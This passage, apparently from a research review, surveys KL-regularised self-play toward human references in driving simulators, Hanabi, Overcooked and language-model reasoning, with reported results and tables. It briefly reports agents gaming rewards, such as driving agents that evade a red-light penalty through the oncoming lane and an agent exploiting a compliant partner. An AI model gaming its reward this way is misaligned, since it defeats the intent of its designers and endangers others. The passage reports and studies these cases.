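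Chang and colleagues tested the quality of the reference more directly in SPACeR. Plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, an agent regularised toward a clone scored 0.716, and one regularised toward a large traffic model scored 0.741. The clone received only what was visible from its own car, while the traffic model received the entire scene, including every vehicle's past movement. The gap was wider in a separate test with pedestrians and cyclists, where the scores were 0.648, 0.668 and 0.729 in the same order.

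The quality of the reference may not fully explain how human-like an agent becomes. In another experiment, they trained smaller versions of the traffic model, the weakest of which scored only 0.636 when it drove by itself. An agent regularised toward that model still scored 0.732, higher than the agent with the cloned reference.

A reference can guide the agent well even if it drives badly by itself. Its errors compound when it controls the car, but as a guide it only has to predict a person's next action in the situation the agent has reached. The agent's own skill keeps the car out of most situations where those predictions would be poor.

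The penalty's weight may also explain part of the difference between the references. Training became unstable when Chang and colleagues used a weight above 0.01 with the cloned reference, while the traffic model worked about equally well with weights up to 1.0. The agent trained with the clone therefore had a very light penalty, which may account for some of its low score. Another complication, noted by Cornelisse and colleagues, is that SPACeR's main agents trained among pedestrians and cyclists who followed recorded paths, so even the plain self-play agent had met some human behaviour.

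### Penalising divergence works better than rewarding likelihood

SPACeR can combine its KL penalty with a reward for actions that are likely under the reference. Chang and colleagues also tested the two separately. Their agents scored 0.70 for realism with the ordinary reward alone, 0.69 when the likelihood reward was added and 0.73 when the KL penalty was added instead. The closest of an agent's simulated paths was on average 14.4 metres from the recorded path with the ordinary reward alone, 21.1 metres with the likelihood reward and 4.1 metres with the KL penalty.

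The definition of the KL divergence helps to explain the difference. With the policy first, as in SPACeR, it splits into two parts:

D(policy ‖ reference) = − Σ policy(a) · ln reference(a) − H(policy)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Reducing the divergence therefore means keeping some variety as well as choosing likely actions, whereas rewarding likelihood only encourages likely actions.

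If 60 per cent of drivers at a junction turn left and the rest turn right, the likelihood reward is highest for an agent that always turns left, while the KL divergence is lowest for one that turns left 60 per cent of the time. In the experiments, entropy fell steadily with the likelihood reward and stayed higher with the KL penalty. Chang and colleagues also found that a regularised agent did not need the reward for reaching a goal. It scored 0.74 with only the KL penalty and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

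### Taking a policy to a new city

Wang and colleagues used regularised self-play to prepare an agent for a city where it had no human driving data. They began with a policy cloned from Boston drivers. The agent then trained by self-play on maps of Singapore, with the Boston clone as its reference and λ = 0.08. In the main tests, copies of one policy controlled all the moving vehicles.

| Driver tested in Singapore | Reached goal | Realism |
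|---|---|---|
| Clone of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Self-play from scratch, no penalty | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Boston clone, then regularised self-play | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges for the regularised agent come from versions saved at different points in training. Practice on the new city's roads more than doubled that agent's success and made its driving more realistic. The unpenalised agent reached its goal more often but drove less like people in Singapore. It started from scratch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of starting with a clone.

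The penalty didn't preserve every human habit. As training went on, the speed and acceleration component of the realism score fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, while the road-use component rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87. A light penalty slowed the drift toward unnatural speeds but didn't stop it.

People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the reference followed the wrong convention for Singapore. The unadapted clone sometimes drifted into the path of oncoming cars. After practice in Singapore, the agent kept left. It had no recordings of local drivers, but the simulator placed cars in the correct lanes, facing the direction of traffic, with goals further along their routes. Leaving the correct side would lead to collisions, and the penalty for those far outweighed the light penalty for disagreeing with the clone. Developers would want this behaviour from a moderate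 weight, but the correct convention came from the map and the starting positions, not from the human reference.

Driving on the other side of the road accounted for little of the clone's failures. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic drove on the right, its success rate rose only from 42.3 to 44.0 per cent. Most of the improvement from regularised self-play came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of trips, while those that involved a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how agents handle new situations, and weaker evidence about how they handle new partners.

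Wang and colleagues tested new partners in two other ways. Among recorded drivers, the adapted agents reached their goals somewhat less often than with copies of themselves, but still did much better than the unadapted clone. They also paired agents from five separate training runs, which barely changed the success rate. In the most successful set of saved versions, the rate was 94.3 per cent both with copies and with agents from other runs.

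They credit the shared human reference for keeping the runs compatible. That is plausible, but they don't report the same test for unpenalised agents, which might also have passed. The test scenes had a median of three vehicles, and in the typical scene only half were moving at the start. Agents with different conventions could drive through many such scenes without getting in each other's way.

### What happens under a heavier penalty?

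Wang and colleagues also varied λ. Theirs is the driving experiment most relevant to the hypothesis about strong penalties, because the agents drove in Singapore, on roads unlike those in the data used to train the reference clone. Heavier penalties produced more realistic driving but fewer successful trips, because they kept the agents closer to a clone that was poorly prepared for the new roads. Even so, agents at both ends of the tested range did much better than the unadapted clone. Much as in Hanabi, a heavier penalty limited adaptation to new situations but didn't prevent it.

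Off-road driving increased with λ in the 2024 study, which fits the same explanation because the clone left the road far more often than the self-play agents did. In SPACeR, by contrast, a weight above 0.01 with the cloned reference made training unstable, as overconfident references did in the robot experiments of Rudner and colleagues. With the simulator's original set of actions, Chang and colleagues had to set a minimum for the clone's probabilities, because values too close to zero made the updates unstable. Training with the traffic model was stable at a weight a hundred times as large, so the weight at which a penalty becomes harmful depends heavily on the reference.

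## Can agents fit human conventions without a human reference?

Recordings of people are expensive to collect, and an agent trained to stay close to a model of human behaviour can copy the model's mistakes, as the agents regularised toward the Boston clone did in Singapore. Some researchers therefore train agents without any human data. Their best evidence comes from Hanabi. When Dizdarević and colleagues compared methods on the challenge they had built around their human proxies, the most successful two-player agent was one trained without human games. In driving, agents trained without human demonstrations have outscored recorded human drivers on standard tests.

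This work rests on the argument that many human conventions aren't arbitrary. People point out playable cards because hints are scarce, and they brake for each other because collisions are dangerous. An agent that learns the task well enough might arrive at the same habits by itself. On this view, drift is a fault of ordinary self-play, which lets copies of one policy benefit from any private code they happen to develop. A better training method could prevent drift without a penalty or a human reference.

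### Other-play makes colour codes useless

Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so the game would be the same if red and yellow traded places throughout. Self-play agents can still give each colour a private meaning that separate training runs don't share. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prevent this by changing self-play as follows:

1. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random relabelling of the colours for each player.
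2. Each player sees cards and gives hints under its own labels, so one player's red may be the other's blue.
3. The algorithm rewards the team's score as usual.

Self-play maximises J(policy, policy). Other-play maximises the average of J(policy, relabelled policy) over all the relabellings, of which Hanabi has 5! = 120.

In the earlier hint game, the red code would then score 1 when the players' labels match and 0 when they don't. Its average would be 0.5, the same as Bob would get by ignoring the hints. If Alice could also signal with ranks, for example using "1" for a playable card and "2" for an unplayable one, relabelling the colours would not affect her code, and it would score 1 every time.

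Other-play also solves the earlier lever game, in which two players have to pull the same lever. The nine levers worth 1 point are interchangeable, but relabelling can't swap the lever worth 0.9 with any other. Agents trained with other-play therefore choose that lever, which self-play would never settle on, and score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each method, using four network designs. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 2.52 points when paired with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised this to 15.32, and adding the card-prediction task raised it to 22.07. Agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed a wider range of strategies and coordinated less well.

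The average scores with people given earlier, 15.8 points for other-play and 9.2 for self-play, come from 20 members of a board game club who each played one game with each kind of agent. Those averages include points earned by teams that went on to lose all three lives, which happened in 9 games with the other-play agent and 17 with the self-play agent. Under the published rule, which gives such teams zero, the averages could have been at most 13.75 and 3.75. The other-play agent still did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on 2 (p = 0.004).

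Other-play removes arbitrary choices between equivalent labels but leaves other arbitrary choices. The reverse rank code, with "2" for a playable card, scores as well as the original, and other-play provides no way to choose between them. One agent trained with other-play learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a private code that still works under any relabelling. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that other-play can't consistently break ties between incompatible best policies. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but researchers wanted to avoid relying on an arbitrary rule.

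### Off-belief learning starts from literal meaning

Off-belief learning goes further and controls how agents interpret each other's actions. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues' *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), an agent learns the best policy assuming that a fixed starting policy chose all past actions and that everyone will follow the new policy from now on.

At level 1, the starting policy acts at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so Bob learns only the hint's literal content. If Alice hints "red", he knows which card is red but not whether it is playable, so he waits. Alice learns to expect this and can add a second hint that the card is a 1. She still chooses her hints to help Bob, but he infers nothing from her choice.

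At level 2, agents interpret past actions as if a level 1 player had chosen them. Such a player shares useful facts, so Bob can infer that a card his partner pointed out is more likely to matter. If she passes up a move that looks good, he can also infer that she probably knows a reason against it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on. This method develops conventions one step at a time instead of letting them emerge from accidents of training.

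Hu and colleagues use a small game to show the advantages and disadvantages of literal reading. Alice sees whether a pet hidden from Bob is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining earns 0.5. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove the barrier and show Bob the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

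Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 points with their own copies. Agents from separate runs choose opposite codes about half the time, so when paired they either earn 10 or lose 10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so he would decline to guess because guessing would earn nothing on average. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5. This avoids misunderstandings but earns 5 points less than a shared code would.

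Given a starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. The starting policy fixes what players believe in every position, so one can work backwards from the best final move. But this works only if players take turns. When two people choose simultaneously between swerving left and right, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning reduces to self-play. Researchers can put the choices in an artificial order, but the order may affect the solution.

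The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores. The clone learned from games on a board game website.

| Agent | With itself | With agents from other runs | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

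Other-play agents worked well with each other but poorly with the clone, so agreement between runs was a poor guide to agreement with people. Level 1 agents did better with the clone despite having no conventions. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played.

Higher levels don't bring an agent closer to every group. Between levels 2 and 4, scores with a partner that signalled mainly by colour rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while scores with one that signalled by rank fell from 15.99 to 14.46. In three-player games, level 2 did best with the clone, averaging 14.09, compared with 17.46 for an all-clone team. Hu and colleagues add that their method doesn't capture people's predictable discards or their ability to establish new conventions during a game.

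### Fictitious co-play trains with a varied pool

Instead of restricting which conventions an agent can learn, developers can prepare it for many of them. Carroll and colleagues had little success in Overcooked with populations of three agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a much larger pool in a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start of training, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
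2. Freeze all 96 saved versions, then train a new agent as a best response to the whole pool.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the earlier versions are less skilled. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The less skilled partners were essential. When paired with a human proxy, the full method averaged 10.6 soup deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained agents. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool didn't help. Much of the difficulty of working with people may therefore come from their mistakes and hesitation rather than their conventions.

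In a trial with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human clone. Participants also preferred it. This is strong evidence that an agent trained without human data can work well with people. However, the agent trained with a clone was a weaker baseline than it appears, because Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and used only half the data for the clone it trained with.

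A later trial with 80 people gave a different result. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a harder kitchen, where players could make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. In that kitchen, the agent trained with a human clone did better than agents trained with fictitious co-play and two other methods that used simulated populations.

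One of those methods is designed to find partners with different strategies, yet its population never learned to use tomatoes. The method avoids strategies that could ruin each other's dishes, which kept it from including both onion and tomato cooks. So even a large pool of partners can lack the strategy a person chooses.

### The Hanabi challenge leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues released a small part of their collection of human games, 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and asked developers to build agents that play well with the hidden proxies. Each entry plays 1,000 games. The table shows the average scores on the initial leaderboard.

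| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Regularised self-play (HDR-IPPO) | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play (IPPO) | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
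| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone of the full collection | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Off-belief learning beat every two-player agent limited to the released human games. The proxies it was tested with were themselves built with cloning and regularised training, which if anything should have favoured the regularised agent. People also rated off-belief agents highly in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, which suggests that this success isn't just due to the proxies.

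But human data still helped in the last row. With the full collection, the best response to a clone beat off-belief learning by about a point and a half, and its three-player score rose by nearly seven points. That agent had an advantage because it learned from the same recordings as the proxies. Still, the leaderboard is better evidence that a few human games are hard to use well than that human games are unnecessary.

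Again, some agents predicted human moves well but played poorly with the human proxies. Among the agents limited to the released games, the clone had the lowest prediction loss on human moves, 0.86, and the worst score with the proxies. The two-player regularised agent predicted human moves better than the off-belief agent, with a loss of 0.96 against 1.33, but scored over eight points less. The off-belief agent had learned a reliable way to play, while the clone and the regularised agent had learned many human moves from too little data to play reliably.

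The order changed with three players. Regularised self-play scored highest among the trained agents, at 14.03, but the researchers had no trained three-player version of off-belief learning to test. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.59 higher without any training specific to Hanabi. That lead could easily be due to chance, since DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and scores range from 0 to 25.

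DeepSeek-R1 also learned from people, because its training included a great deal of human writing. A written description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, so instructions can evidently convey some of what a recording would. Even so, the model still scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and current language models may do better.

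### GIGAFLOW and the norms in its reward

The largest experiment in self-play without human recordings is in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in GIGAFLOW, a simulator they built. One network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at once, on eight maps that the simulator stretched, sheared and flipped.

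The simulator also gave each road user its own weights for the parts of the reward. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the policy was given that user's weights but not anyone else's, so it had to cope with drivers whose habits it couldn't predict. This serves much the same purpose as the pool of partners in fictitious co-play, except that a single network plays all the partners.

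The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On the benchmark based on Waymo's recordings, it was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In a long simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The simulated result shows skill more than compatibility with human drivers, because the same policy drove every car, with weights that put safety first. In the Waymo test, the other cars followed recorded paths but simple rules controlled their speed, so they weren't fully human partners either.

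Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the driving as naturalistic and report a realism score of 0.62 on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A car moving at constant speed in Singapore scores 0.61. The two scores are only roughly comparable, but they are close enough that 0.62 is weak evidence that the policy drives like a person.

The agent learned to merge, negotiate roundabouts and make way for others without recordings of human drivers. But its reward already contained several human norms. It favoured staying in the centre of a lane and facing the right way, and it penalised running red lights, running stop signs and accelerating harshly. The maps supplied the direction of each lane. Someone still had to know how people drive and write those conventions into the reward and maps.

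*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW, shows what can happen when one of those norms is missing. The researchers trained agents by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They left out any penalty for crossing stop lines because most of those lines there mean "give way", so a car should stop only if another is coming.

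They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one waiting to join from a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time, contrary to the traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed who gave way in only one encounter. The agents had learned that one car must yield, which follows from the penalty for colliding, but not the human rule that it should be the car on the side road.

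The agents also stopped for only 39 per cent of the people waiting at pedestrian crossings. Some agents exploited a gap in the red-light rule, which penalised a car only if it crossed the line in its own lane. They drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

These agents had networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and far less training, and they did worse on the benchmarks. More training might fix some of their mistakes, but it is less likely to teach them who has priority, because the reward is the same whichever car gives way. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to program a check for whether a car yielded properly. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with their 30-minute reference.

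### What DriveZero adds

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, September 2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, took the approach closer to real roads. The team first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning from random starting weights, giving it the exact positions of everything around it. They then trained a second agent, which has only cameras, to copy the teacher's driving instead of a person's.

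The training still used human driving in two ways. The researchers built the teacher's practice scenes from 922,703 moments in recorded traffic, and they took its short-term goals from places the recorded driver went next. The teacher's reward combined penalties for serious errors with scores for safety, comfort and following the rules. The researchers multiplied the scores together so that the teacher couldn't make up for a very bad score with a good one.

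The camera agent scored 95.3 on a benchmark where the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The human drivers had full or nearly full marks for safety and comfort, but only 87.5 for progress along the route. The agent scored slightly lower than people on every safety measure, but its 92.5 for progress gave it the higher overall score. The unpenalised agents of Cornelisse and colleagues similarly hurried to their goals. In several scenes that the Xiaomi team shows, the person hesitates or waits on a clear road while the agent drives on. Driving on earns a higher score on a benchmark that rewards progress, but another driver might not expect it.

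A smaller experiment compares human and artificial examples more directly. Camera agents scored 93.92 when they learned from human drives and 93.61 when they learned from the teacher's drives in the same scenes. Learning from the teacher gave a higher score, 94.41, only after the researchers added its drives to other destinations, and recordings can't show how a person would have driven to those. The teacher's examples helped because they were varied, and there is no sign that each one was better than a human example.

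*DriveZero* also reports that the teacher's policy has driven a small fleet of real vehicles, including on a crowded city street. For this version, the researchers let the policy control some of the surrounding cars during training, because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. These drives show that a policy trained without human demonstrations can handle real traffic, but they don't show how easily the people around it can predict what it will do.

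### Conventions that an agent has to observe

Methods without a human reference work best when a human habit follows from the task. Agents that interpret hints literally learn to give informative ones, and agents that need to avoid crashes learn to give way. But these methods give an agent no way to learn which of two equally good conventions its partners use.

H-Group and Referential Sieve show the limit of training without a human reference, because they give the same colour hint different meanings. Both meanings survive any relabelling of the colours, so other-play provides no basis for choosing between them, and neither is part of the hint's literal meaning. A varied pool of training partners might contain both systems, but the agent would still have to work out which one its partner was using, perhaps after losing a life. A developer could write the right rule into the reward or the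 instructions, but only after finding out what people do.

The traffic experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that an agent may need very little information to choose the right convention. In their landmark game, 13 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one of the 6,840 possible codes. The agent can learn the rest of the task through self-play, without people.

Liang and colleagues trained a model on games between simulated agents so that it could generate new partners with many different styles. They then used a small set of human games to focus the model on styles close to those of people. An agent trained with these partners scored highest with real people in both kitchens, ahead of agents whose partners came only from simulation or only from human data.

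A human reference helps only if it matches the conventions of the people the agent will meet. In the hint game, suppose the reference interprets a hint as the future partner intends with probability r. An agent that copies the reference scores r on average, while one that ignores hints scores 0.5. If the reference comes from a group that uses the opposite code, r is close to zero, and the agent would do better without a reference. A penalty for departing from Referential Sieve could harm an agent in the same way if it later joined an H-Group team.

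Too little data causes a different problem, because the penalty can then make agents copy mistakes that aren't part of any human convention. This may be why agents trained with Cornelisse and colleagues' 10-minute reference made fewer successful trips than agents trained without a reference. But a weak reference can still be better than ordinary self-play. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, the agent regularised toward a clone of the released games scored 2.6 points more than ordinary self-play.

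## Do the two hypotheses carry over to language models?

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty as in Hanabi and driving, but their reference is only partly human and the model usually has no partner to coordinate with. The hypothesis about strong penalties carries over fairly well, because a fixed reference has held back models that were learning to reason. The hypothesis about missing penalties carries over less directly, because training has made models' reasoning drift from what people would write even with a penalty in place.

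### A reference that is only partly human

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. The penalty compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026, normally with the policy first in the KL divergence.

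The reference first learned to predict text that people wrote, much as a clone learns to predict moves. Developers then tune it further on examples that may come from other models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller "distilled" models on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning by a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Some of the experiments below use a distilled model as the reference, so their penalty preserves another model's habits as well as people's.

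The reward is different too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. For maths and programming, a simple program can check the answer instead. Either way, drift comes less from private conventions than from errors in the reward or from what it leaves out, such as whether a person can follow the reasoning. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible reasoning that leads to very wrong answers.

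Step-by-step reasoning in a language model resembles self-play in one way. The same policy writes the working and then uses it to produce an answer, so the working only has to be useful to the model itself.

Many of these experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, a correct answer counts as +1.73 and a wrong one as −0.58. Multiplying every reward by 25 would leave these numbers unchanged, so the units of reward don't alter the effect of λ, unlike in Hanabi. Other details differ between studies, including answer length and how the algorithm averages over tokens.

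### Negotiators whose English drifted

Researchers saw private conventions develop in English before large language models became common. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and could earn up to 10 points, but both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a clone on these conversations and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

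When they let both negotiators learn, the language diverged from human English, so they kept the partner fixed as a clone and added one round of imitation after every four reinforcement learning updates. They used no KL penalty. The table gives average scores, counting a failed negotiation as zero. "Planning" means the agent simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message.

| Agent | Score with the clone | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
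|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Clone with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score with the clone by 1.7 points but brought no gain with people. The clone compromised too readily, so the agent could learn to bargain hard with a partner that gave in. Negotiations with people more often ended without a deal. When people did agree, the trained agent earned slightly more than the clone did, 6.4 points against 6.2. Hu and colleagues suspected the same problem in Hanabi, where an agent seemed to have exploited its cloned partner.

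The fixes did keep the language close to English. The agent's prediction loss on human messages was about 1.77, compared with 1.70 for the clone. Lewis and colleagues add that even this small increase might come from different decisions about what to say rather than from worse English.

Later researchers tried other ways to prevent drift:

- Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, treated translation as a game between two agents. Communication was best when they rewarded both probable English and a match between the words and a picture.
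- Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task.
- Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, had one agent write instructions for another in a strategy game. Training on many tasks at once made the instructions keep more of their ordinary meanings.

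Agents can write fluent English and still use it in ways that differ from human convention. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this pragmatic drift, a gap between what a speaker's message means to a human listener and what the speaker expects it to mean. In the paper's experiments, even a speaker that was guaranteed to know the language perfectly formed conventions with its listener that differed from human ones, because the two learned together.

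A penalty based only on how probable a sentence is in English would miss such a change. In the hint game, "red" and "yellow" are both ordinary words, whichever one means "play". A reference could detect the change if it predicted what a person would say about the particular picture, as the Hanabi clone predicts a hint from the cards.

With newer models, self-play may mainly reduce variety. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used cooperative and competitive versions of the same negotiation game. Self-play made the conversations less diverse and didn't appear to teach negotiation tactics.

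### Does trained reasoning become harder to read?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first tuning it on examples of reasoning, and rewarded it only for the correctness and format of its answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

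This happened with a KL penalty of λ = 0.001. However, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps, so by the end the reference had gone through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this to let the model explore while keeping training stable, since a model can move a long way from its starting point over thousands of steps.

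The closed-form solution from the Hanabi example shows how much a moving reference weakens the penalty. If each round reaches its best policy and the values stay the same, every round multiplies the human probabilities by exp(Q/λ) again. After K rounds, the policy is the same as after one round with the original reference and a weight of λ/K. In the first Hanabi position, at λ = 0.1, the private hint becomes more likely than the human one after 15 rounds. Real training rarely reaches the best policy in each round, but with a moving reference the penalty still mainly limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it moves from the original.

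DeepSeek dealt with the language mixing by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a distilled model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same, and programming performance fell slightly. DeepSeek doesn't give the KL setting for this test, so the test shows the effect of the new reward but not of the KL penalty.

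*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from two companies on 500 maths problems, each given in both Chinese and English. The table shows how often the models' answers mixed the two languages.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese problems | English problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% | 0.0% |
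| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and feedback | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus the language reward | 27.1% | 0.0% |

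DeepSeek trained both DeepSeek-R1 models with the penalty on. The comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the models differ in many other ways. The result also conflicts with DeepSeek's account, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages less than DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they generated answers by always taking the most likely token.

They also examined versions of another model saved during reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training went on, and among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages were more often correct. GRPO therefore reinforced the mixing. This looks like drift caused by a missing reward, since the training rewards correct answers but not staying in one language for the reader's sake.

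Mixing languages can be useful. When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to answer Chinese problems only in Chinese, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). But the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model seems to have learned to switch to English, which usually helps, and to have done so even where Chinese would have worked better.

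Some of this language switching is also quite human. In many of the examples, the model used an English technical term in a Chinese sentence, as bilingual people often do. In others, it got stuck and carried on entirely in English. Counting the switches doesn't measure how much harder they make the reasoning for a person to follow.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite the language reward. When the question was in neither English nor Chinese, its distilled versions also mixed languages more than the models they were built from. Imitation can therefore pass the habit on, and penalising a model for moving away from a distilled model could preserve it.

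DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reads more naturally than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's partly because it was trained on edited examples. Annotators rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and another model used these as a guide for rewriting more. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Text that sounds human is weak evidence that a model solved the problem as a person would.

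### Why some developers dropped the penalty

By 2025, many developers of reasoning models had stopped using a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, briefly argues that developers want this restriction when they tune a model to suit human preferences, but that it is unnecessary for a model learning to reason at length, which has to move far from that point.

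The DAPO system scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 30 per cent for the team's basic version of GRPO. The team credits that gain to changes other than removing the penalty, such as better handling of overlong answers and skipping questions where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The team did not report a separate measurement of the effect of removing the penalty.

DAPO also kept the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. At the usual 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so the team raised the upper limit to 28 per cent to let unlikely tokens become common sooner. Like the trust-region penalties described earlier, this limit doesn't prevent gradual drift.

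*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing different penalty weights in the second stage of training, with a distilled DeepSeek model as the reference. At λ = 0.001, the model quickly moved back toward the reference, and its AIME score hardly improved further. The researchers then trained without a penalty.

This is close to what the hypothesis about strong penalties predicts, although a weight of 0.001 looks tiny. According to the closed-form solution, it should have little effect, because even a small chance of a correct answer should outweigh such a light penalty. Training may turn out differently because the reward is noisy and arrives once per answer, while the penalty acts on every token. A weight that barely changes the best policy could still slow or reverse the model's progress toward it.

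*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.0001, and got better maths results and longer answers with the smaller weight. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero also found that a penalty limited how much answers lengthened. But the survey lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

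DeepSeek suggests that some penalties shorten answers because they add up over the tokens. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token for differing from the reference model. A difference of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens and 100 over 10,000, so the model may avoid long reasoning even when it would help. The version of GRPO described in *DAPO* averages the penalty over each answer's tokens, so it doesn't penalise length in the same way.

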